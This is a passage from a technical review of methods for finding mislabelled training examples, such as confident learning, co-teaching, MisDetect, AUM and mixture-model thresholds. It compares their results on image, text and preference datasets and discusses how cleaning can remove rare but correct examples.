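Confident learning changes the first two steps so that no model scores an example it has trained on. Li and colleagues split the training set into four parts and trained four models for 10 epochs, each on three of the parts. They then used each model to predict the labels of the part left out of its training. For every class, confident learning calculates the average probability that the models give to that class on the examples labelled with it. If this average is 0.6 for "cat", an image labelled "dog" counts as a probable cat when the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.65, but not when it gives 0.55.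 Counting such cases for each pair of classes gives a rough estimate of how many labels are wrong, and so how many to flag. No model can have memorised the labels it is used to check, but wrong labels in the three parts it trained on still affect its predictions.

### Selecting examples during training

Co-teaching (2018) trains two networks together, and each picks low-loss examples for the other to learn from. It makes a new selection in every batch while the final model is training and never produces a list of flagged examples. A single network that chose its own examples would tend to reinforce its early mistakes, but a second network may not share them. The user has to supply an estimate of the noise rate, which determines how many examples to pick.

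On CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, Pleiss and colleagues measured a test error of 43.3% with ordinary training and 13.5% with co-teaching. Deleting the images that AUM flagged and training again gave 12.5%, and training on only the correctly labelled images gave 9.7%. When 80% of the labels were wrong, co-teaching reduced the error only from 83.4% to 80.7%, while AUM reduced it to 45.6%.

Deng, Chai and colleagues (2024), in *MisDetect*, combine the two approaches. Their method removes suspicious examples during training, but its purpose is to find as many wrong labels as possible. Each round has four steps:

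1. Train the network for three epochs.
2. Treat examples as suspects if their loss is more than one standard deviation above the mean, and add those more than one standard deviation below it to a clean pool.
3. Estimate how far each suspect would move the weights of a model trained only on the clean pool.
4. Remove the suspects that would move the weights most, and continue training without them.

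The third step is meant to protect correct examples that the network has not learned yet. It can protect only some of them, because a rare but correct example may also change the weights a lot. On a census dataset, this step improved the F1 score by about 3%.

The rounds stop when the early loss is no longer informative. To detect this, Deng and colleagues divide each example's loss by the total loss and calculate the entropy of these shares. Suppose two of ten examples are mislabelled. At the start all ten have the same loss, so the entropy is 2.30. Once the network has learned the correct labels, the two mislabelled examples might account for 80% of the total loss, and the entropy falls to about 1.47. When the network starts to fit the wrong labels, the shares become more equal and the entropy rises again. The rounds stop after the entropy has risen for three epochs in a row. The method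 then applies a second classifier to the remaining examples, using their early losses and the labels of their nearest neighbours.

MisDetect still requires a rough estimate of the noise rate. If the rate is between 10% and 30%, Deng and colleagues remove 4% of the dataset per round, because they found that networks start to fit wrong labels after about five rounds. They suggest having experts check a small sample to find which range the rate falls in.

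On CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels wrong, MisDetect had an F1 score of 0.86, compared with 0.79 for co-teaching and 0.74 for confident learning. On CIFAR-100 the scores were 0.79, 0.61 and 0.48 respectively. Deng and colleagues used co-teaching as a detector by flagging the training examples that its final model misclassified. These flags were slightly more precise than MisDetect's but missed more errors. Co-teaching was designed to train a classifier, which it can do well without finding every wrong label. The wrong labels were random in 12 of the study's 15 datasets, which favours loss-based methods.

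### Four ways to set the threshold

The simplest approach is to remove a fixed fraction of the dataset. *Outlier Gradient Analysis* (Chhabra, Li and colleagues, 2025) removes the examples whose parameter gradients lie furthest from the rest. Its experiments removed 5% of the training images whatever the noise rate. On the noisiest CIFAR-10N labels, accuracy rose from 82.3% to 84.2% with the best of three ways of finding outliers. Since 40% of those labels are wrong, removing 5% of the images can eliminate at most an eighth of the errors. On a dataset with no errors, the same rule would still discard 5% of the data. The paper lists the choice of this fraction as a limitation.

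A mixture model estimates the fraction from the losses themselves. It assumes that the losses come from two overlapping bell curves, one for correct labels and one for wrong labels, and adjusts the centre, width and weight of each curve until their sum matches the observed losses. The probability that an example with loss ℓ has a wrong label is then

P(wrong | ℓ) = π_w N(ℓ; μ_w, σ_w) / [π_w N(ℓ; μ_w, σ_w) + π_c N(ℓ; μ_c, σ_c)]

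Here N is the height of a normal curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, π is the share of examples under that curve, and the subscripts w and c stand for wrong and correct labels.

Suppose that 80% of the labels are correct, with a mean loss of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and that the wrong labels have a mean loss of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.6. A loss of 0.8 is three standard deviations above the mean for correct labels and two below the mean for wrong ones. Multiplying the height of each normal curve at 0.8 by that group's share of the labels gives 0.8 × 0.0222 = 0.0177 for a correct label and 0.2 × 0.0900 = 0.0180 for a wrong one, so the probability that the label is wrong is about 50%. That probability rises from 4% at a loss of 0.6 to 98% at a loss of 1.0.

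If the losses followed these curves, flagging everything above 0.8 would find 98% of the wrong labels with a precision above 99%. MisDetect's rule, the mean plus one standard deviation, would set the threshold at 1.35 and miss about 14% of the wrong labels. The share of wrong labels also matters. If it were only 5% and the curves had the same centres and widths, an example with a loss of 0.8 would have an 18% chance of being mislabelled.

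Real losses fit these two curves less well. The curve for correct labels puts 16% of its losses below zero, but cross-entropy is never negative, so some researchers rescale the losses to between 0 and 1 and fit beta distributions, which stay within that range. Neither version has a separate curve for hard examples, so these can be classed as mislabelled because their losses are high. The losses must also be measured early in training, before the two curves merge.

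Pleiss and colleagues avoid assumptions about the shape of the curves by adding deliberate errors to the dataset. They invent an extra class and assign some randomly chosen training images to it. They don't use random real classes because this would correct some images that were already mislabelled. With c real classes and N images, they relabel N/(c + 1) of them, or about 4,090 of the 45,000 images in their CIFAR-10 training set. The network can fit these labels only by memorising them, so their AUMs indicate what AUMs to expect from wrong labels on this dataset. They then flag any remaining image whose AUM is no higher than the 99th percentile of the relabelled images' AUMs.

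The reference images cannot be judged in the same run, so a second run uses a different set. Both runs stop about halfway through normal training, so together they take roughly as much computation as training one network. A universal threshold such as an AUM of zero would not work, because with 40% symmetric noise on CIFAR-100, up to 40% of the correctly labelled images had a negative AUM. When Pleiss and colleagues removed different amounts of the ordinary CIFAR-100 data in order of AUM, the final model was most accurate when the cutoff was close to the one set using the reference images.

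However, the reference images resemble random errors. In the earlier example, where 40% of the birds have the label "dog", the network gives that label a probability of about 0.4, but it gives the invented class only about 1/(c + 1) on a reference image. The mislabelled birds therefore look less suspicious than the reference images, and many fall below the flagging threshold. On CIFAR-10 with 40% asymmetric noise, cleaning reduced the test error only from 43.7% to 41.3%, while removing all the wrong labels would have reduced it to 10.8%.

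With a clean validation set, a practitioner can try several thresholds and keep the one that gives the best final model. Chibane, George and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, removed the most suspicious 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of the training data, trained a classifier on the rest each time, and kept the classifier with the lowest validation loss. This measures the final model's performance directly, but it requires many training runs. The validation labels also need to be right, because when they are noisy, removing nothing tends to score best. The choice of thresholds matters too. One of the datasets had only 3% wrong labels, so even removing 10% discarded mostly correct examples.

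### Calibrating the scoring model

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the predictions it makes with a probability of 0.8 should be correct. Chibane and colleagues tested whether calibrating the scoring model improves cleaning. They compared the model's outputs on held-out examples with the true classes, then fitted a curve that converts each output into the observed frequency. One version used isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never decreases, and the other used Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve.

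Calibration can change the ranking because a model may be underconfident about one class and overconfident about another. Suppose a spam filter gives a typical message labelled "spam" a 0.6 probability of being spam, and gives a message labelled "legitimate" a 0.7 probability of being legitimate. The first message looks more suspicious. But if 95% of the messages with a spam probability of 0.6 are spam, calibration raises the first probability to 0.95 and reverses the order. Calibration also makes the detector less likely to flag examples from rare classes merely because those classes are rare.

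Chibane and colleagues ran the whole pipeline with four detectors on 19 text and tabular datasets, whose labels came from automatic rules that were wrong between 3% and 50% of the time. They measured the final classifier's loss on clean test data. Isotonic regression lowered this loss on 12 to 15 of the datasets, depending on the detector, and raised it on one to four. Platt scaling gave similar results.

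The gains varied widely between datasets. On a set of Amazon reviews, the test loss was 0.63 without cleaning, 0.58 with ordinary AUM, 0.34 with calibrated AUM and 0.33 after removing all the mislabelled examples and no others. On a dataset about tennis, calibration made no visible difference, but even perfect removal lowered the loss only from 0.37 to 0.36.

A few dozen held-out examples were enough for calibration to help, and the benefit levelled off after a few hundred. When the held-out labels were as noisy as the training labels, calibration did not improve the results on average. All the models were linear classifiers, so the size of the benefit for deep networks is unknown.

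### What a false flag costs

The best threshold also depends on what happens to the flagged examples.

| Action | If the label is wrong | If the label is right |
|---|---|---|
| **Deletion** | The error disappears, along with a usable input. | The model loses a correct example. |
| **Relabelling** | The label becomes right if the proposed class is right. | A correct label becomes wrong. |
| **Down-weighting** | The error keeps some influence. | The correct example loses some influence. |
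| **Human review** | The reviewer can correct the label. | The reviewer loses time, but the label stays. |

Deleting one correct example usually does little harm if the dataset contains many like it, but can do a lot if the example is rare. Automatic relabelling keeps more data, but both the flag and the new label have to be right. In Li and colleagues' label-swap audit, the proposed class is the true one for a median of 73% of the wrong labels. Suppose that the same share holds for the flagged examples and that 940 of 1,000 flags are correct. Relabelling would correct about 686 errors, leave 254 labels wrong and make 60 correct labels wrong, for a total of 314 wrong labels. Deleting all 1,000 examples would leave no wrong labels among them, but would lose 60 correct examples and the 686 that relabelling would have repaired. The choice is easier with only two classes, because a correctly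 flagged example must belong to the other class. Relabelling then reduces the number of errors whenever more than half of the flags are correct.

Down-weighting multiplies each example's loss by a number between 0 and 1, such as the mixture model's probability that the label is correct. In the calculation above, an example with a loss of 0.8 would get a weight of 0.5. This avoids a hard decision about borderline cases, but it is hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from accurate weights. On CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, Pleiss and colleagues found that giving every example a new random weight in each epoch reduced the test error from 43.3% to 22.8%. A method that learned a weight for each example reduced it only to 29.2%. Random weights contain no information about the labels, so they probably helped by making memorisation harder.

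False flags do the least harm when people review the flagged examples, but human review is the most expensive option. A reviewer can work down the ranking until errors become too rare to justify the time, without setting a threshold in advance. In *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026), people checked ImageNet labels that two highly accurate models had flagged, and the share of real errors fell as the models' confidence fell.

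### Does cleaning improve the final model?

For each of their 22 combinations of model and noisy labels, Li and colleagues applied the label-swap audit to the final model, deleted the flagged examples, and retrained with the same settings and random seed. Test accuracy rose in every case, by 11.5 percentage points on average. Deleting the same number of random examples changed accuracy by between −1.7 and +1.8 points, so the gain depended on which examples they removed. On datasets without added errors, where the audit flags very few examples, accuracy changed by at most 0.13 points.

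For the 11 noisy datasets with ViT-S, they also deleted the examples with the highest loss under the final model and, separately, those that confident learning flagged. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Labels | No cleaning | Final loss | Label-swap audit | Confident learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, 9% wrong | 94.6 | 96.0 | 96.3 | 97.0 |
| CIFAR-10N, 40% wrong | 72.1 | 81.0 | 89.1 | 90.5 |
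| CIFAR-10, 60% symmetric | 48.1 | 75.5 | 94.7 | 94.0 |
| CIFAR-100N, 40% wrong | 68.9 | 73.0 | 75.7 | 78.9 |
| Food-101N, 18% wrong | 80.3 | 81.4 | 82.2 | 82.3 |
| Average of all 11 | 77.3 | 85.8 | 90.2 | 90.3 |

Removing examples by their final loss still achieved well over half of the gain, although the final loss is a much weaker sign of mislabelling than the loss earlier in training. About 75% of the examples removed this way were mislabelled, a smaller share than with either of the other methods.

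The audit and confident learning have almost the same average accuracy, but confident learning was better on all six datasets with human or web labels, by 0.1 to 3.2 points. The audit did better mainly on symmetric noise. Confident learning removed up to 2.8 times as many examples, including many that were correctly labelled. On Food-101N, only 45% of the examples it removed were mislabelled, yet the final model was as accurate as with the audit. On these datasets, keeping a mislabelled example seems to reduce overall accuracy more than deleting a correctly labelled one.

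These gains are measured against models that were trained on the uncleaned data and had memorised nearly all of its wrong labels. Stopping their training earlier would have reduced the harm from those labels, so cleaning would have helped less.

Cleaning also helps less when people have not added errors on purpose. Pleiss and colleagues used AUM and the reference images to clean several ordinary datasets. On a set of web images in 50 classes, removing 17.8% of the data lowered the test error from 21.4% to 19.8%. On the original CIFAR-100, removing 13% lowered it from 33.0% to 31.8%. On ImageNet, removing 2.7% raised it slightly, from 24.2% to 24.4%.

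Better detection does not always produce a better model. In a small experiment with 250 training points, 20 of them mislabelled, Chhabra and colleagues compared three ways of finding outlying gradients. Two methods based on the gradient's size correctly identified 98% of the points as mislabelled or not, but removing the points they flagged reduced the classifier's accuracy from 90% to 87%. A third method, which isolates unusual points through random splits of the data, identified only 96% correctly but raised the classifier's accuracy to 96%. The test set had just 100 points, so the drop from 90% to 87% could be chance. Still, wrongly deleting a few points can matter if they define the boundary between the classes.

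In *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026), cleaning did not help. The task was to predict which of 870,514 apps Google would remove from its store. Three detectors agreed on 7,598 suspicious apps, and deleting these lowered the classifier's AUROC by 0.0003. They made up less than 1% of the data, so even perfect flags could hardly have changed the result. Deleting all the apps that one of the detectors had flagged lowered the AUROC by 0.0232, from a baseline of about 0.79, because this also removed many useful examples. The test labels contained errors too, which may have hidden part of any benefit.

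### Cleaning data for language models

The same procedure applies to fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a language model to a particular task. Chhabra and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels in four English text-classification datasets and fine-tuned RoBERTa on the 70% of examples that each method rated best. Removing examples with outlying gradients gave the best test results on three datasets and tied with another method on the fourth. At least a third of the removed examples must have had correct labels, since the researchers removed 30% of the data but had mislabelled only 20%.

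*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes a larger test on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which people chose the better of two answers from an AI assistant. Here a wrong label means that the worse answer is marked as the better one. The score in this test estimates how much each pair contributes to a model's predictions and does not use the training loss, but the later steps are the same. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B, a language model with nine billion parameters, on four versions of the data:

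- The original version had 160,490 pairs.
- The score-only version left out 8,344 pairs with extreme scores.
- The sanitised version left out only the pairs that an automated arbitrator had confirmed as errors.
- The repaired version reversed the preference in 2,890 pairs and left out 974 in which both answers were faulty.

Training on the repaired version gave the best results, but the model ranked only 50 more test pairs correctly than the one trained on the original data, a gain of about 0.6 percentage points. Chance may account for some of this difference. The score-only version achieved most of this gain, even though the arbitrator had judged 4,969 of its 8,344 deleted pairs to be consistent. Deleting them reduced accuracy only slightly in such a large dataset, and the score-only version needed no calls to the arbitrator.

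## When are hard but correct examples removed?

Correct examples are most likely to have a high loss when they show a rare kind of input, and deleting these does the most harm because the model has few similar examples to learn from. Some of these mistaken removals come from how people apply a score, and a better procedure can prevent them. Others are unavoidable because nothing in the training data distinguishes the rare example from an error.

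### One photograph, two possible truths

Annotators could identify the sidewinder labelled "Saharan horned viper" only by tracing the photograph to Utah. If a training set had a single picture of such a snake, the pixels and label could be the same whether the photograph was taken in the Sahara, making the label right, or in Utah, making it wrong. Training runs with the same starting weights and batches would then be identical in both cases. They would produce the same loss, input gradient and margin at every epoch, so any score calculated from these would also be the same.

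A hard but correct example and a mislabelled one are usually different images, but they can still get the same scores. If the network gives the label a probability of 0.05, the loss is 3.0, whether the image is an unusual snake with the right label or an ordinary dog labelled "cat". The input gradient may not distinguish them either, because fitting a label that no nearby example shares requires the same kind of spike in the network's output in both cases.

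Suppose that 9,000 of 10,000 examples resemble many others, while each of the remaining 1,000 is the only one of its kind. In both groups, 5% of the labels are wrong. If the 450 mislabelled ordinary examples and all 1,000 isolated ones have high losses, a loss threshold flags 1,450 examples, of which 500 are mislabelled. The precision is 34%, and the other 950 flagged examples are isolated ones with correct labels.

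A better detector could avoid flagging the isolated labels, since nothing in the data contradicts them. It would flag 450 examples, all of them real errors, but miss the other 50 errors. Finding those requires outside information, such as an expert's opinion or more examples of the same kind.

### A rare class that loses all its correct examples

*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (December 2025) provides the clearest documented failure. One of its datasets, DermaMNIST, contains 10,015 images of skin lesions in seven classes of very unequal size. To imitate human errors, the researchers trained a classifier on correctly labelled images and used its predictions to choose plausible wrong labels. Each training image had its own probability of being mislabelled, 20% on average.

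They then trained networks with co-teaching, which keeps the examples with the smallest losses, and gave it the true noise rate. Co-teaching kept almost all correctly labelled images of the largest class. In two minority classes, it discarded every correctly labelled image early in training, and accuracy on those classes fell to zero. Overall accuracy was 73.1% with co-teaching, compared with 80.0% for ordinary training on all the noisy labels.

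Correctly labelled examples from a rare class can be removed because their losses start high. Suppose 70% of the labels name one class, 10% another and 1% a third. A network that has learned only these frequencies has a loss of 0.36 on the first label, 2.30 on the second and 4.61 on the third. An image of the common class that has the second label by mistake therefore has a lower loss than a correctly labelled image from the rarest class. Dropping the 20% of examples with the highest losses would remove the rare class first. The network then stops training on those images, so their losses stay high and the next selection drops them again.

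The losses in the benchmark fit this explanation. In the two classes that disappeared, correctly labelled images had higher losses than most mislabelled images in the dataset. Classes of intermediate size kept most of their correctly labelled images, along with many mislabelled ones.

Overall accuracy can hide the problem. With 50% noise, co-teaching had higher overall accuracy than ordinary training (65.7% against 55.4%) but lower accuracy on most classes other than the largest.

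The researchers also studied the effect of class size using PathMNIST, a set of tissue images in nine classes of similar size. Co-teaching beat ordinary training on every class. They then removed images until the largest class had 100 times as many as the smallest. With 20% noise, co-teaching still had higher overall accuracy (87.6% against 82.5%) but did worse on the minority classes. The image source and noise procedure were unchanged, so the unequal class sizes are the likely cause, although the dataset also became smaller.

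The failure also occurred with real labels. On retinal photographs that community health workers graded for diabetic eye disease, co-teaching matched ordinary training on the three mildest grades but failed completely on the two most severe.

### Rare groups inside a class

A large class may also contain a minority that the class label doesn't reveal. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) studied a filter that protects privacy by removing training examples the model is likely to memorise. An outsider can often tell from a memorised example's low loss that it was in the training data. The filter can rank examples by the size of their parameter gradient or by their margin, which are also common scores for finding wrong labels.

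In August 2026, the researchers reported a test on ColoredMNIST, a set of red and blue handwritten digits labelled even or odd. In its most extreme version, 99.5% of the even digits are red and 99.5% of the odd digits are blue. A network can classify nearly all the digits correctly using colour alone, but it would then misclassify blue even digits and red odd ones. The table shows the percentage of each group that the filter removed.

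| Share of each class with its usual colour | Red even (majority) | Blue even (minority) | Red odd (minority) | Blue odd (majority) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 1.2 | 100 | 100 | 1.1 |
| 95% | 0.3 | 27.6 | 21.4 | 0.6 |
| 90% | 0.5 | 12.2 | 8.6 | 0.8 |
| 75% | 0.8 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 1.1 |

The minority's removal rate falls as the minority grows, partly because the filter removed a similar share of all digits in every version (between 1.6% and 1.7%, if the two classes are about equal in size). A larger minority therefore could not lose as large a share. In the 75% version, the minority groups made up a quarter of the data but still accounted for about 57% of the removals.

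Modi and colleagues also trained without the filter and measured how easily an attacker could detect a single added digit. They report this as ε, where an attack can be up to e^ε times as likely to signal that the digit is present when it is as when it isn't. In the 75% version, ε was 1.145 for a minority digit (a ratio of about 3.1) and 0.043 for a majority digit (about 1.04), so the model had memorised the minority digit much more. They conclude that a bias against minorities is almost built into any method that prevents memorisation. In their test, the filter also reduced accuracy more for the minority groups.

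### What rare examples contribute

Removing memorised examples can do harm because memorising them can help with new data. Feldman's long-tail theory explains why. In his model, the data come from many subgroups, a few common and most rare, which differ so much that a learner cannot classify one accurately until it has been trained on a member of it.

Suppose a training set has 100,000 examples. One per cent of all data comes from 1,000 subgroups, each of which accounts for one example in 100,000. Another one per cent comes from 100,000 subgroups that are each a hundred times rarer. On average, about 368 of the more common subgroups and 990 of the rarer ones appear exactly once in the training data. Memorising the 368 examples lets the model classify 0.37% of future data that it would otherwise have to guess. Memorising the 990 adds only 0.01%. Since one example isn't enough to determine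 how common its subgroup is, the model has to memorise all 1,358 to gain the 0.37%.

Some of these isolated examples will have wrong labels, but memorising them does limited damage because few future inputs resemble them. If 5% of the isolated labels are wrong, a model that memorises them all gets 95% of these subgroups right. Deleting the examples would be better only if the model could classify more than 95% of the subgroups correctly without them. Such a model would usually have given the correct labels a high probability early on, so their losses would not have been suspicious.

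This reasoning favours keeping isolated examples when their labels are about as reliable as the rest. But labels on rare or ambiguous inputs are often less reliable. If half of those labels were wrong, deleting the examples would be better whenever the model could predict the correct labels for their subgroups more than half the time without them. A wrong label on a rare disease may also matter far more than its small effect on average accuracy suggests.

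Feldman and Zhang tested the theory by removing the ImageNet training images with memorisation values of at least 0.3, about 32% of the set, and retraining. Accuracy on test images fell by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 points when a random 32% was removed. The memorised images were therefore more useful than average, even though they included mislabelled images and outliers that probably contributed little or nothing. The valid but unusual images among them must have contributed more than the 0.8-point difference suggests.

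The theory also predicts that individual training images should matter for individual test images. Feldman and Zhang define the influence of training example i on test example j as

infl(i, j) = P(the model is right on j, after training on all the data) − P(the model is right on j, after training without example i)

ImageNet was found to contain 1,641 pairs of a training image and a test image from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation value of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image. These pairs involved 1,462 test images, or 2.9% of the test set. For 1,298 of them, only one training image had an influence that large. The two images in most pairs were clearly similar. A cleaning method that deleted one of these training images would make the model less likely to recognise the paired test image.

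The values come from a limited number of training runs, so some pairs probably crossed the thresholds by chance. Still, the visual similarity between paired examples suggests that many of the connections are real. Memorisation mattered much less on MNIST, which has many examples of each digit and little variation among them. Removing high-loss examples should be safer on such datasets than on those with thousands of rare variations.

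### Comparing each example with its own class

The simplest remedy for the DermaMNIST failure is to give each class its own threshold. Examples from a rare class can then have higher losses than those from a common class without all being removed. Confident learning does something similar, comparing each predicted probability with an average for the class.

The medical benchmark tested thresholds that depend on class size. For class k with n_k examples, the position between two chosen limits is

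α_k = (log n_k − log n_min) / (log n_max − log n_min)

where n_min and n_max are the sizes of the smallest and largest classes. With classes of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 images, the middle class gets a threshold halfway between the limits. The intention is to demand less confidence from the network on rare classes. As printed, however, the paper's next formula gives the smallest class the limit meant for large classes, so anyone using the method should check the direction.

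The researchers added these thresholds to DISC, which selects examples by the network's confidence and relabels some of the others. Accuracy rose from 45.2% to 57.2% on the retinal photographs graded by health workers, where ordinary training reached 46.4%, and from 54.0% to 68.5% on a larger retinal dataset, where ordinary training reached 65.6%. But the researchers also changed the loss function and the first phase of training, so the results don't show how much the thresholds contributed. They describe the improvements as marginal. The figures are overall accuracies, so they don't show whether the rare classes recovered.

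Modi and colleagues' filter has an option that removes the k highest-scoring examples from every class, because gradients are naturally larger in some classes than in others. This removes a larger share of the examples in small classes. If k is 50, a class of 10,000 loses 0.5% of its examples and a class of 100 loses half. Removing the same percentage from each class would avoid this imbalance, but it assumes that all classes have the same noise rate.

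Thresholds for each class can protect rare examples only if those examples belong to a rare class. They could not protect the blue even digits in ColoredMNIST, which have the same label as the red majority. Separate thresholds for subgroups would require knowing the subgroups in advance. Wrong labels can also distort the class sizes. If 1,000 images from a common class are mislabelled and 100 of them get the label of a class with 100 images, at least half the images with that label are now mislabelled.

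### Following the direction of learning

Many hard examples share features with other examples of their class. A dog in an unusual pose still has fur, ears and legs like other dogs, so training on those dogs gradually helps the network recognise it. A cat labelled "dog" gets no such help with its label. Both may have a high loss early on, but the network's prediction should move towards "dog" for the unusual dog and towards "cat" for the mislabelled cat.

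Pan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking*, use this difference to rescue correct examples that other methods reject. After each epoch t, they calculate the gap between the probability of the given label y and that of every other class c:

d_c(t) = p_y(t) − p_c(t)

The method keeps an example if all the gaps tend to rise, which means the network is moving towards the given label faster than towards any alternative. The gaps can be negative throughout, so the method can keep an example whose label the network doesn't yet predict.

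To decide whether a gap is rising, they use the Mann–Kendall test, which compares every pair of epochs. It counts +1 if the later gap is larger and −1 if it is smaller. For a positive total S over n epochs, the test statistic is

Z = (S − 1) / √[n(n − 1)(2n + 5)/18]

The method requires Z to exceed 2.33 for every other class, a significance level of 1%. Selection starts after 30 epochs, when there are 435 pairs of epochs to compare, and the probability must rise in about 65% of them. One sudden jump therefore has little effect on the result.

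Pan and colleagues combined confidence tracking with several detectors by keeping every example that either method selected. On CIFAR-100, averaged over four types of noise, adding confidence tracking to a mixture model raised the share of correctly labelled images kept from 69% to 82%. Adding it to AUM raised the share only from 84% to 86%. The precision of the selection stayed about the same. In a random sample, the images that only the combined method kept also looked more varied, with rockets at different stages of launch and clocks of many designs.

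The effect of confidence tracking on the final classifier depended on the noise. With 40% asymmetric noise, adding it to the mixture model raised test accuracy from 65.3% to 68.8%. Adding it to AUM with 20% symmetric noise made almost no difference (72.5% against 72.6%). Random wrong labels are already fairly easy to separate by their loss, so fewer correct examples are removed by mistake.

Confidence tracking assumes that an image is more likely to have its true label than any other single label, and confidence must be recorded before memorisation dominates training. Pan and colleagues rely on the other selection method to keep most mislabelled images out of training. They acknowledge that networks may fit wrong labels within the first few epochs on some datasets, and that selection methods may treat uncommon items as noise.

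Only an isolated example's own updates affect it directly, and these raise the probability of its label whether the label is right or wrong. Confidence tracking would therefore keep both correctly and incorrectly labelled isolated examples, which is better than removing both if most of their labels are correct. But it can still remove a rare image that resembles a common class, because training on other examples pulls the image's prediction towards that class.

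Li, Zheng and colleagues use a similar idea in their signed entropy score. Entropy alone cannot separate hard from mislabelled examples, because the network is uncertain about both, so the score counts entropy as negative until the network predicts the example's label and as positive after that. Suppose a hard example has entropies of 0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 over five epochs, and the network predicts its label from the third epoch onwards. Its signed sum is zero. A mislabelled example with entropies of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, whose label the network predicts only in the last epoch, has a signed sum of −2.0. The unsigned sums, 2.2 and 2.6, are much closer together.

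In the experiments, using the sign raised the F1 score from 62% to 78% when 20% of the labels in the prostate dataset were wrong. With 50% wrong labels, using all 150 epochs instead of only the first 50 raised the F1 score from 75% to 82%. This fits the idea that hard examples need time to make up for their early negative values.

Even so, at the 50% noise rate, the method flagged 14% of correctly labelled images of benign tissue and between 22% and 26% of those in each of the three cancer grades. Benign tissue was the smallest class and had the lowest false-alarm rate, which Li, Zheng and colleagues take as a sign that the method doesn't remove minorities disproportionately. But the imbalance was mild, since this class had about 4,100 images and the others had between 6,400 and 7,000 each. The skin lesion dataset would have been a harder test, because it comes from the same collection as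 DermaMNIST. With 10% of its labels wrong, the method's F1 score was only about 50%.

The signed sum works if the network learns to predict a hard example's correct label well before it memorises the wrong labels. An isolated example has no similar examples to help the network learn its label early. If the network fits a rare correct label and a rare wrong label only by memorising them, its predictions differ from both labels for equally long, and the two examples get similar scores. Li, Zheng and colleagues also assume that every image has one right label, so their method does not cover ambiguous images.

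### Giving the network more evidence, or taking it away

Another approach is to change the training data and see how the network responds. In *A Tale of Two Long Tails*, D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues (2021) took the images the network was uncertain about and gave it extra augmented copies, which are copies altered by, for example, cropping or flipping. They found that the network then learned unusual images and noisy images at different rates.

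Augmentation should help when the altered copies of an image reveal something useful. A closer crop of a partly hidden dog may show an ear that resembles those of other dogs, while a crop of a cat labelled "dog" still looks like a cat. If an image is unlike anything else in the dataset, its copies may be too. Training on them then helps the network fit the label, whether it is right or wrong. Augmentation also cannot add information missing from the image, such as where a photograph of a snake was taken.

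Second-split forgetting measures how quickly a network forgets examples from the first half of a dataset once it trains only on the second half. *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (Maini, Garg and colleagues, 2022) introduced the score and reported that networks forget mislabelled examples quickly and rare ones more slowly. If a cat in the first half is labelled "dog", the second half contains many correctly labelled cats, and training on them soon changes the network's prediction to "cat". A rare snake has no counterpart in the second half, so training on that half is less likely to change the network's prediction for it.

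This remedy comes closest to measuring whether other examples contradict a label. However, Garg and colleagues tested it by comparing mislabelled images with all the others, most of which are easy, so its good results don't show how well it separates mislabelled images from rare, correctly labelled ones.

The method relies on the second half containing examples that contradict a wrong label. An isolated wrong label has none, so the network may remember it for as long as an isolated correct label. The score can even flag a correct label. Suppose two pictures of the same rare snake fall into different halves, with the correct label in the first half and a wrong one in the second. The network may forget the correct label because the second picture contradicts it, and the score would then flag it as a mistake.

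### Loss functions that ignore the hardest examples

Detectors work better if their scoring model has not memorised the wrong labels. Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth (2025), in *Hard Samples, Bad Labels*, therefore tested two loss functions that reduce the effect of examples whose labels have a low probability p:

Blurry Loss = −p^γ ln p

Piecewise-zero Loss = 0 if p ≤ c, and −ln p otherwise

The settings γ and c control how many examples are affected. With Piecewise-zero Loss, an example has no gradient, and so no influence on the weights, when p, the probability the network gives its label, is below the cutoff c. Blurry Loss goes further and trains the network against the label when p is below e^(−1/γ), because reducing the loss then means making the label even less probable. For γ = 0.5, this happens whenever p is below 0.135.

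Piecewise-zero Loss does not work in this form on an untrained network. With 100 classes, an untrained network gives each label a probability of about 0.01, which is below the cutoff of 0.02 that worked well on CIFAR-100, so the loss would exclude nearly every example. Pellegrino and colleagues therefore train with ordinary cross-entropy for one epoch before switching. The label probabilities of correct examples can rise above the cutoff during that epoch, but if the network learns an example slowly, its probability may still be too low.

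The results for detection were mixed. The table gives F1 scores for finding uniformly random wrong labels in CIFAR-100.

| Detector and noise rate | Cross-entropy | Blurry Loss | Piecewise-zero Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident learning, 10% wrong | 0.503 | 0.507 | 0.510 |
| Confident learning, 40% wrong | 0.712 | 0.800 | 0.801 |
| AUM, 10% wrong | 0.745 | 0.759 | 0.882 |
| AUM, 40% wrong | 0.920 | 0.926 | 0.886 |

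At 40% noise with confident learning, an older robust loss function called generalised cross-entropy also reached 0.800. Pellegrino and colleagues compared the best of several settings for their own functions with the recommended settings for the older ones, which favours their functions. They found no setting that was best in every case. Tuning could raise recall considerably while lowering precision somewhat, which they consider worthwhile when experts review the flagged examples.

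This trade-off is less favourable for hard examples. Once an image falls below the cutoff, the probability of its label can rise only through training on other images. A dog in an unusual pose can recover because other dogs share its features, but an isolated image may never recover. Blurry Loss can push the probability down further. The probability then stays low for the rest of training, so the image looks even more like an error. The same feedback made the selection in DermaMNIST fail, and it makes these loss functions risky for the final classifier and for any scoring model whose flags lead to automatic deletion.

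## Which bad examples escape detection?

Detectors also give unsuspicious scores to some bad examples. Some escape because the model has already memorised their labels by the time the loss is measured, and recording the loss during the early epochs prevents these misses. Others escape from the start because the model can predict their bad labels from features that many examples share.

### Mistakes that form a pattern

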